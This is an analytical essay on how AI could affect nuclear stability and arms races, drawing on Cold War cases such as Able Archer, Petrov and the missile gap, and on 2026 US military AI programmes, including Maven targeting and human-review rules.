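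Some of the fears rested on wrong assumptions. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. According to the advisory board, the missiles lacked the range to reach Moscow.

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the KGB and East Germany's Stasi worked together to look for signs of a coming attack. In February 1983 Moscow sent its stations abroad a list of things to watch, including bomb shelters, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. The National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation that has published many of the documents, considers many of the items on the list very poor indicators. Others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack.

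In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The KGB had told its officers that a real attack would probably begin under cover of an exercise, so knowing that Able Archer was an exercise could not reassure them. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

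Each side could have continued to alarm the other, but the officers running Able Archer did not respond to the Soviet alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that they had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

Historians and officials still disagree about how close this came to war. In its 1984 estimates, US intelligence firmly concluded that Soviet leaders saw no danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda. Six years later the advisory board rejected that conclusion and wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive also thinks the fear was real and disputes descriptions of the episode as a "non crisis", but it found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

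The model's part in this is even less certain. A passage in the board's review, with its source blacked out, mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the figure falling below 40. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and wrote that its influence on the Soviet leadership was "not clear". Several leaders had trained as engineers, and the board guessed that this might have made them trust a number. There is strong evidence that some leaders were afraid, but only weak evidence that they came close to acting on the model. The Kremlin also exploited the scare at home, according to the CIA, but its fear could still have been real.

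The board recommended weighting each explanation of a rival's behaviour by how likely it was and by how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Washington might cancel a few exercises unnecessarily if it wrongly believed that Moscow was frightened, but it might stage an exercise that set off a war if it wrongly believed that Moscow was bluffing. The pre-emption threshold is calculated in a similar way, but here the calculation favours restraint.

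### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer, software in a new Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more within minutes. The crew on duty checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures showed no missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm.

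*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts Petrov's reasons, which resemble the base-rate calculation. He thought a sudden attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, the system was new and known to make mistakes, and the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. According to armscontrol.ru, the system had reported five launches because clouds were reflecting sunlight.

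Podvig thinks a catastrophe would have been "extremely unlikely" even if Petrov had trusted the machine, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* repeats the common view that nuclear war could easily have followed. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain of command automatically, and other officers would probably have recognised it as false. If they had not, the most the leadership could have done was issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

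Podvig's account is more convincing because it traces what would have happened after Petrov's report, although he cautions that Soviet records of such incidents are fragmentary. His account also fits other false alarms. In January 1978, while a party official was visiting, the commander of a radar site ran a training program without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command centre. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to hit, and nobody started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

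Knowing that their equipment was unreliable partly protected the people in these cases. A much more reliable AI system could weaken that protection, because an officer who had seen no false alarms for ten years might believe the first one. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people usually do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be sure that they are correct. Petrov could check the software's conclusion against the satellite's pictures, but an officer who sees only "missile attack, 99 per cent" has no evidence to check it against.

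Russia's published doctrine now allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" that missiles are on their way, which would leave less time for such checks. Podvig suspects that the wording may be intended to keep an attacker uncertain and that Russia's basic procedures have changed little.

### Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

The fall in Blue's threshold from 70 to 20 per cent depended on the assumption that Blue could find Red's missiles. Nuclear powers make this difficult by putting some missiles on trucks and submarines. Davis (2019) warned in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* that AI able to locate and target such forces could upset deterrence, as could the mere belief that AI had this ability. Drones might watch mobile launchers while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence. At sea, sensors might detect submarines passing through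 narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

An attacker trying to destroy mobile missile launchers would have to follow all of them at once and keep sending their new positions to its weapons. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Submarines are even harder to track, because small underwater drones have little power and signals travel poorly through seawater.

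A first strike also has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose Red has 50 mobile launchers and Blue has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Blue's chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |

Even with a 99 per cent success rate, Blue would run a 39 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation, which should deter most governments. But Red would run a 61 per cent risk of losing every launcher, so tracking could make Red desperate even though Blue would still not be safe from retaliation. Red does not know Blue's real success rate, so an exaggerated claim about AI tracking could frighten it almost as much as a system that worked.

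*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that tracking is unlikely to threaten these forces soon, but that the danger would grow if AI advanced faster than most experts assumed. It cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but AI solved a Millennium Problem nine years later, in September 2026. The article's arguments that depend on slow progress in software are therefore weaker than they look, and much weaker than those that depend on batteries, seawater and the travel time of weapons.

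### Second-strike confidence and the use of AI

The same article sets out arguments on both sides for four military uses of AI:

| Use of AI | How it could increase the risk of nuclear war | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Officers trust a false alarm, or commanders remove the officers | Armed forces test such systems strictly, and faster detection leaves more time to think |
| Tracking nuclear forces | A rival fears losing its missiles and strikes first | Hitting many moving or submerged targets at once is very hard |
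| Uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines | Nobody is on board to notice a mistake | They could stay out for months, making retaliation more certain |
| Faster conventional war | Leaders fear defeat before they can decide, and delegate launch authority or plan to launch on warning | Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat |

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that people's trust in AI will change as they gain experience with it. At first they may trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm. Eventually their trust should better match what the system can do. The early period is the most dangerous, although a little too much distrust may be useful when a system warns of a missile attack.

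Horowitz mainly argues that states confident of their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack gains too little from reacting a few minutes sooner to justify the risk of a machine's mistakes. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. Russia's interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo could reflect its reliance on nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. Authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers may also prefer machines for that reason.

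The thesis is plausible, and Soviet behaviour in 1983 gives it some support. Fear of a surprise attack encouraged the KGB to rely on a doubtful model, while nobody had to act on Petrov's alarm because the plan was to retaliate after an attack. But Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about AI itself. Most nuclear powers have not automated these decisions, and several have pledged not to.

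A government's confidence in its missiles also depends on what it thinks they are for. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that after a surprise American attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 it needed for its wartime objectives. A leader who only wanted to deter a war might have thought that far more than enough, even if a general who wanted to win one saw a disastrous shortage. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but counted on those to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

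A state with secure nuclear forces can also make its rival insecure. If Blue has submarines that would survive an attack, it may see no need to automate its launch decisions. But if it also builds a system to track Red's launchers, Red may automate its warning system or give local commanders authority to launch. This would raise the risk of a mistaken attack on Blue, even though Blue had been cautious with its own nuclear weapons.

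### How better warning can prevent a war

Better warning can correct a false fear as well as create one. In the original example, one alarm raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 per cent. If Blue then checks a second, independent system that would also catch 99 per cent of attacks, and it detects nothing, the estimate falls back to 1 in 10,000. Petrov made roughly this kind of check when he looked at the satellite pictures.

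AI could make it faster to check a warning of attack. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 minutes to compare the data from every sensor. If software did the comparison in two minutes, leaders would have 28 minutes to decide instead of 18. The extra ten minutes would help only if leaders used them to think and did not let their generals plan for a faster launch.

Davis expects that over longer periods AI will help analysts combine intelligence from many sources, which should improve stability if it leads to better-informed decisions. The combined intelligence could show that four supply ships were joining a scheduled exercise, or that forces at a supposed exercise had brought far more fuel and ammunition than they needed for it. A country would have less reason to try a surprise attack if it expected others to notice its preparations.

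Each side can therefore benefit from being watched. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, because they might be the only people able to convince its rival that it was not preparing an attack. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online discussion of the book, quotes the passage. Schelling also argued that a country could gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, or they cannot do business.

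The same sensors can be used for both reassurance and attack. Daily photographs of Red's missile bases could show Blue that the launchers were still in their garages, without revealing their current positions once they dispersed. Tracking every launcher minute by minute would reassure Blue slightly more, but it would also give Blue a target list for a first strike.

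## How forecasts of a rival's strength drive an arms race

Governments also forecast how strong a rival will be several years from now, because new aircraft and missiles can take that long to design and build. If Blue overestimates Red's future strength, it orders more drones than it needs rather than sounding an alarm. Red notices the order and raises its next forecast of Blue's strength.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, modelled this process between the world wars. In Richardson's model, a country builds up faster when its rival has more arms and when it has a standing grievance, and more slowly when its own arms are already a heavy burden. In symbols, Blue's arms, B, change at the rate

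dB/dt = kR − aB + g

where R is Red's arms, k is the reaction rate, a is the burden and g is the grievance. Red's equation is the same with B and R swapped. The burden includes upkeep and the reluctance of taxpayers. The grievance is whatever would make Blue arm even if Red had nothing, such as the dispute over the island.

Suppose both sides have a reaction rate of 0.8, a burden of 1 and a grievance of 1. Each arsenal stops changing at 5 units, because 0.8 × 5 − 5 + 1 = 0. If neither side reacted to the other, each arsenal would stop at 1 unit. So four-fifths of each arsenal exists only because the two sides react to each other, even though neither government has made a mistake.

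Richardson compared the model with the arms budgets of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913 and found a close fit. But five years of budgets contain only four yearly changes, which many other models could also fit.

### Reacting to a forecast

Blue cannot see exactly what Red has, so it reacts to an estimate. If both sides multiply the other's true strength by m, the reaction rate becomes mk, and both settle at g/(a − mk):

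| Both sides' estimate of the other | Reaction to each real unit | Where both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Accurate | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10% too high | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 20% too high | 0.96 | 25 |
| 25% too high | 1.00 | Nowhere |

If each side overestimates the other's arsenal by 20 per cent, both arsenals end up five times as large as they would be with accurate estimates, because each side buys extra weapons in response and the other then overestimates those too. At 25 per cent, the reaction to the rival cancels out the burden, and the grievance adds one unit to each arsenal every year until something outside the model, such as bankruptcy, stops the growth.

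These two races would be hard to tell apart at the start. If both sides begin with 5 units, after three years each side has 7.3 units with a 20 per cent error and 8 with a 25 per cent error. The outcome changes a lot if one government estimates its rival accurately. If Blue overestimates Red by 25 per cent but Red estimates Blue correctly, the race stops with Blue at 10 units and Red at 9.

Overestimates are common partly because a shortage of weapons seems worse than a surplus. Suppose Blue's analysts think that Red will have between 50 and 150 missiles, with every number equally likely. Suppose also that failing to prepare for a missile is four times as bad for Blue as preparing for one that doesn't exist. Blue should then plan for 130 missiles, because there is a 20 per cent chance that Red has more and an 80 per cent chance that it has fewer, so the lower probability of a shortfall offsets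 its greater harm. This policy is sensible for one country, but it sets the planning figure 30 per cent above the average forecast. If both sides follow it, neither reaches a level at which it stops building.

Secrecy makes this worse by widening the range of estimates. If photographs let Blue narrow its estimate to between 90 and 110 missiles, Blue can be just as cautious and plan for only 106. When both sides can narrow their estimates this way, they settle at about 6.6 units.

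Analysts may also work for an organisation whose budget depends on the threat, which can bias their estimates even if they don't lie. An air force choosing between two defensible estimates of enemy bombers, for example, has a reason to prefer the larger one.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. A Soviet air display in 1955 contributed a lot to this belief. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts then allowed for aircraft under repair or elsewhere and assumed there could be 40. The correction was reasonable, but the original count was wrong, so the estimate was up to four times the number of aircraft that had flown.

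In 1956 US intelligence projected about 90 Bison and 130 Bear bombers by the middle of the next year. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* later put the real numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, about a third of the projected total. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, set out the next two years' estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. Together they show how the forecast shrank:

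| Year of forecast | Bombers in 1957 | In 1958 | In 1959 | In 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | About 220 | – | – | About 800 |
| 1957 | 90–150 | 150–250 | 250–450 | – |
| 1958 | – | 100–125 | 100–150 | – |

Photographs from American U-2 spy planes corrected much of the error. In July 1956 the planes flew over nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. The White House used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers, but it could not reveal the source, so the argument in Congress continued. Forecasts for later years came down slowly because photographs of airfields could show how many bombers the Soviet Union had but not how many it planned to build. By 1958 analysts thought the Soviet Union had probably decided against a rapid build-up of its existing bombers.

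American fears then shifted to Soviet intercontinental missiles. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists what different American agencies had forecast a year earlier. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the current number of launchers at 10 to 25.

| Agency | Forecast for mid-1961 | Compared with 10–25 launchers | Forecast for mid-1963 |
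|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 2–5 times too high | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 6–15 times too high | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 8–20 times too high | 700 |

The order of the forecasts fits the agencies' interests. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But even the lowest forecast was at least double the true figure, and the CIA had no missile force to pay for, so budgets cannot explain the whole error. Before satellites photographed most of the Soviet Union, analysts had to guess how many missiles it would build based on how many they thought it *could* build. The same 1961 estimate strongly supported the analysts' earlier figures for medium-range missiles, so they had not exaggerated everything.

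The build-up continued after the correction. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its force rapidly later in the 1960s. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts had by then often been too low. Analysts who cut every estimate to make up for the missile gap overestimate would have made these underestimates worse.

### What machine forecasts could change

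Software could prevent some of these mistakes. Recognizing that the same ten bombers have flown past twice is much the same problem as recognizing that a radar and a drone have detected the same ship. Software can also count the aircraft at every airfield in each new satellite image, so analysts would have to guess less.

Another advantage is that a machine can report the range of possible values and let others decide how cautious to be. A minister who sees "100 missiles, probably between 50 and 150" next to a planning figure of 130 can ask why the figure is higher. Analysts can also score the forecasts before the five years are up by checking each year's intermediate figure. Soviet bomber production, for example, fell behind the American forecast within a year.

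But developers could also build the exaggeration into the software. If they train it on old intelligence estimates instead of later corrected counts, it will reproduce the analysts' tendency to exaggerate. If they penalise it more heavily for underestimates than for overestimates, its output will already include a safety margin, and officials who do not know this may add their own. Two 30 per cent margins make an estimate 69 per cent too high. And if Blue's software extrapolates from the number of Red drones around the island during a crisis, it will treat Red's response to Blue as a long-term trend.

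Military AI is particularly hard to estimate because analysts can count drones in satellite images but can't see how good their software is. Two drones that look identical may differ greatly in how well they find targets, and a software update could change both overnight. This widens the range of plausible estimates, which leads cautious planners to assume a stronger rival. Estimates can also be too low, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI in general would improve.

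### The American strategy of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", wrote that "speed wins", and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a funding review.

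Hegseth did not name China or estimate any rival's strength in the memo, though the memo has a classified annex. He also wrote that the United States was already ahead. In Richardson's terms, the public case for speed looks more like a grievance than a reaction, because it does not depend on how strong the other side is.

The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", three of which directly concern forecasting and machines that fight machines. Swarm Forge brings elite military units and technology companies together to test "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities". In its first demonstration, on 8 January, troops in Florida sent four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks, with one drone guiding the rest. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that an official would not say whether the drones used AI.

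In its March request for proposals, the Pentagon admitted that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in large, coordinated numbers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026). It asked for swarms ready to hand over to military units within 90 days, but the June trial required only four drones flying at once. The Pentagon chose 25 companies to take part, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026).

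Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation "to ensure we stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that it develops new tactics using data from live exercises, in partnership with DARPA. The programmers of a simulation like this have to decide how good the enemy's drones are. If, out of caution, they make the drones 30 per cent better than the evidence suggests, the simulation will overstate how many drones the United States needs.

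Breaking Defense called Project Grant the "most mysteriously described" of the seven. Its stated purpose is to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Stanley said that it draws on both military and intelligence data, and that Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China, helps lead it. The wording might mean that the United States would vary where it sends its forces and use software to measure how China responds. If so, the project would depend on forecasts of how a rival reacts to one's own moves, and AI systems have been worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. China could also mistake a test of its reactions for preparations to attack.

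Planned spending has grown along with the projects. The Pentagon sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Defence Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and its planners aim to have it partly operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

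Officials sometimes point to rivals' strength to justify particular purchases. The Pentagon had ordered 30,000 attack drones by June 2026 and planned to order 60,000 more in September. Owen West, whose office helped run the drone programme, said adversaries were expanding their drone forces "at an alarming rate", according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

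The analysts of 1960 disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they agreed on what counted as a missile. Stanley's testimony shows how much comparisons of AI investment depend on what people count. He cited estimates that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion over recent decades in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. China is far ahead on these figures, but they leave out private American spending on AI infrastructure, which Stanley told Congress exceeded $400 billion in 2025 alone.

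### Chinese doctrine and a parade in Beijing

Chinese military writers expect AI to change war as much as computer networks did, and call the result "intelligentized" warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Some officers go further, such as Chen Hanghui of a Chinese army college, who has written of a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow and armies have to hand much of command to machines.

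*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, argues that rivals' ideas about intelligentized warfare put pressure on American forces to adopt AI faster. The analyst Elsa Kania found in 2017 that Chinese strategists were also closely studying American military AI projects, so each side's plans partly depend on how it interprets the other's.

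Gregory Allen, an American analyst who met Chinese officials and experts, reported in 2019 that they feared an AI arms race. One official thought that countries might attack each other more readily if only machines were at risk, and others expected misunderstandings to make unintended escalation more likely. Security experts in China and the United States have since called for guardrails on military AI, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). These concerns do not show that the Chinese military will be cautious, since American officials shared many of them while buying more drones.

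The clearest recent example of one side reacting to the other began on 3 September 2025, when China paraded drones designed to fly into battle alongside crewed fighters. The analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* thought China was working on five types, four of which were on show. China also displayed larger uncrewed fighters, a kind the United States is not publicly developing, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

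Pentagon officials concluded that their programme was behind and pressed American companies to speed up, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Indian Express as *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). In March 2026 the American company Anduril started building a similar aircraft, the Fury, at an Ohio factory, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

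This looks like an example of Richardson's reaction term, but the effect may have been small. The Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop the aircraft in 2024, well before the parade, so the parade can at most have sped up an existing programme. The link also rests on statements by unnamed officials, who had a reason to present the early start as a response to China.

A parade is also weak evidence of strength, as the bombers of 1955 showed. Observers can learn from one that a type of aircraft exists, but not how many there are or whether its software works. The United States can now check far more of what it sees. The New York Times reported that American, Chinese and Russian operatives were watching each other's factories and arms deals, but it remained unclear which country was furthest ahead.

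### How much rivalry explains

Two countries can build up at the same time without reacting to each other. Both may have watched the war in Ukraine, where each side soon countered the other's new weapons, and decided that they needed cheap drones. Hegseth cited Ukraine and slow American procurement when he announced the new command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Bureaucratic habit also contributes to buildups. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the January strategy was the Pentagon's third in four years and had much in common with the 2023 one.

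Companies can also benefit when a rival seems threatening. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* quotes an executive at Palantir, a Pentagon software supplier, who said the West had "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blamed regulation and bureaucracy. Statistical studies of the Cold War often found that a country's previous budget predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did.

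If rivalry drives spending, spending plans should shrink when a forecast of the rival's strength falls. The Cold War evidence is mixed. President Eisenhower refused extra bombers after photographs had undermined the bomber gap, but the Minuteman programme continued after the missile gap was discredited. Industry and rivalry can also reinforce each other. A company that exaggerates China's strength in effect increases the error in Richardson's model, and it can win contracts that way only because politicians already fear China. Budgets and industry probably explain much of the level of American spending, while fear of China helps to explain which programmes are accelerated.

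Horowitz, who has also worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, objects to the term "arms race". He told the New York Times that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and "we don't talk about an electricity ...". The comparison fits much of what the Pentagon is buying. By May 2026, 1.2 million people had used its general AI platform, and helping an American clerk find a regulation faster does China no harm. Black similarly argues that AI's effect on military power will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. But Horowitz's objection doesn't apply to the 30,000 attack drones. A rival has to prepare for those, and Richardson's equation fits them about as well as it fitted battleships.

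Arms races do not always lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly. The political scientist Michael Wallace did find a strong link in 1979, when he examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 that took place during an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71. But Wallace counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, so many of his cases came from a few large wars. Paul Diehl used different methods in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up ended in war. Hostility could also cause both the arms race and the war, in which case stopping the race would not remove the danger.

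What the two sides buy may matter more than how much they spend. If Blue and Red spend ten years competing to build more submarines, both will probably end up with less reason to strike first in a crisis. If they compete to track each other's launchers instead, they could become much more afraid of each other while spending far less.

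## Human control, technical brakes and agreements between rivals

Most proposals for limiting these dangers start with a rule that a person must approve each attack. The rule directly slows fast reactions, because two sides cannot go through twenty rounds of attack and counterattack in two minutes if an officer must approve each attack. It does less to reduce the pressure to strike first, since a frightened officer can approve a pre-emptive attack, and it does nothing to limit arms racing.

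### Whether people refuse

Human approval makes a difference only if the person sometimes refuses. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students watch several gauges in a simple flight simulator while doing another task. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, these students noticed it only 59 per cent of the time, while students without a computer noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students using it followed the instruction 65 per cent of the time.

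Skitka's group later found that holding people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the errors, but adding a second crew member did not. Professionals may also do better than students. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled experiments on medical software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

Training also helps, but perhaps not if it is brief. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI slightly distrusted it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A one-day course could therefore leave an officer more trusting of AI than no course would.

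Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 40 of them are mistakes. Reviewers who reject bad advice 35 per cent of the time, like Skitka's students, would stop 14 of the mistakes and approve 26. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent would approve four, but both groups would satisfy the rule that a person must approve each attack.

### Target review in the Iran campaign

In 2026 US forces fighting Iran used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

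Accounts of the campaign often mention 1,000 targets, but they do not all count the same thing. Ten reviewers working round the clock (an illustrative number) have 14,400 minutes a day between them, which allows very different amounts of time for each target:

| Rate | What it counts | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | The most that Maven can propose | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | Targets struck on the first day | 14 minutes |
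| 300–500 a day | Targets struck daily once the pace had settled | 29–48 minutes |

The hourly figure comes from Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, but there is no sign that people approved targets at that rate. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes CSIS for the settled pace, which was reached after three weeks. That pace fits the total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 320 a day, that Vision of Humanity attributes to US Central Command. Even the 14-minute figure may be too low for the first day, because planners usually prepare many targets before a war begins.

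Much less is known about the review itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers "supposedly" check every target before a strike. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that statement does not specify which decisions are critical. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the software, declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. Public accounts do not show how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how often they refused. The refusal rate would be the most useful of these figures.

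Fourteen minutes may be long enough. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that rate, ten hours of work on a target included 18 minutes of analysis. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up targeting without making judgments worse, but it also cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a famous Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Each person was doing the work of about 100, so not all of the time saved went into analysis.

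According to Tech Brew, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in US military tests as of 2024, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. Reviewers would therefore have had mistakes to find, though Maven has probably improved since then. An object it misidentifies does not automatically become a target.

On 28 February an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, by the Arms Control Association's count. It is unclear whether AI played a part. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the building was once part of a military complex. If the target records were out of date, a reviewer relying on them could have approved the strike even after an hour's study. A recent photograph might have helped more than extra time, much as satellite pictures helped Petrov in 1983.

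### What American rules require

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. An American colonel who worked on defences against drones said in 2021 that it did, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls that claim "simply wrong". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the directive never defines this phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

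The 2023 directive is being rewritten. President Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026, with a 90-day deadline, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was still no new version at the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post story. Nobody had reported one by early December either, so the 2023 version appears to be still in force.

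Congress may set firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version is vaguer about weapons, but it would extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The directive could then cover some of the software that affects a war before anyone fires. Congress had not passed a final bill in mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

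Suppliers can also impose limits, though a government can get round them. Anthropic, whose LLM Claude powered Maven's language features, refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon also signed agreements with other AI companies. Trump's memorandum also tells agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on.

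### Brakes inside the machine

Engineers can build some limits into the weapons, such as a pause on automated retaliation. In the earlier example of drones near the island, each reply used up 1.2 times as many drones as the last, and Red ran out after 90 seconds. If both sides' drones had to wait for a person to decide after three automatic replies, the exchange would stop after 18 seconds and use up about five drones.

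Unlike the exchange that halted trading in 2010, Blue can pause only its own side, and if its drones stop fighting altogether, Red can destroy them. Blue could avoid much of this risk by letting its drones keep shooting down whatever flies at them, as a Phalanx gun does, but requiring an officer's approval before they attack the launcher that fired. This would bring Blue's response factor close to zero, and the fighting would die down even if Red kept its own rules. But Red's launcher could go on firing until Blue runs out of interceptors, so the officer has to answer before then.

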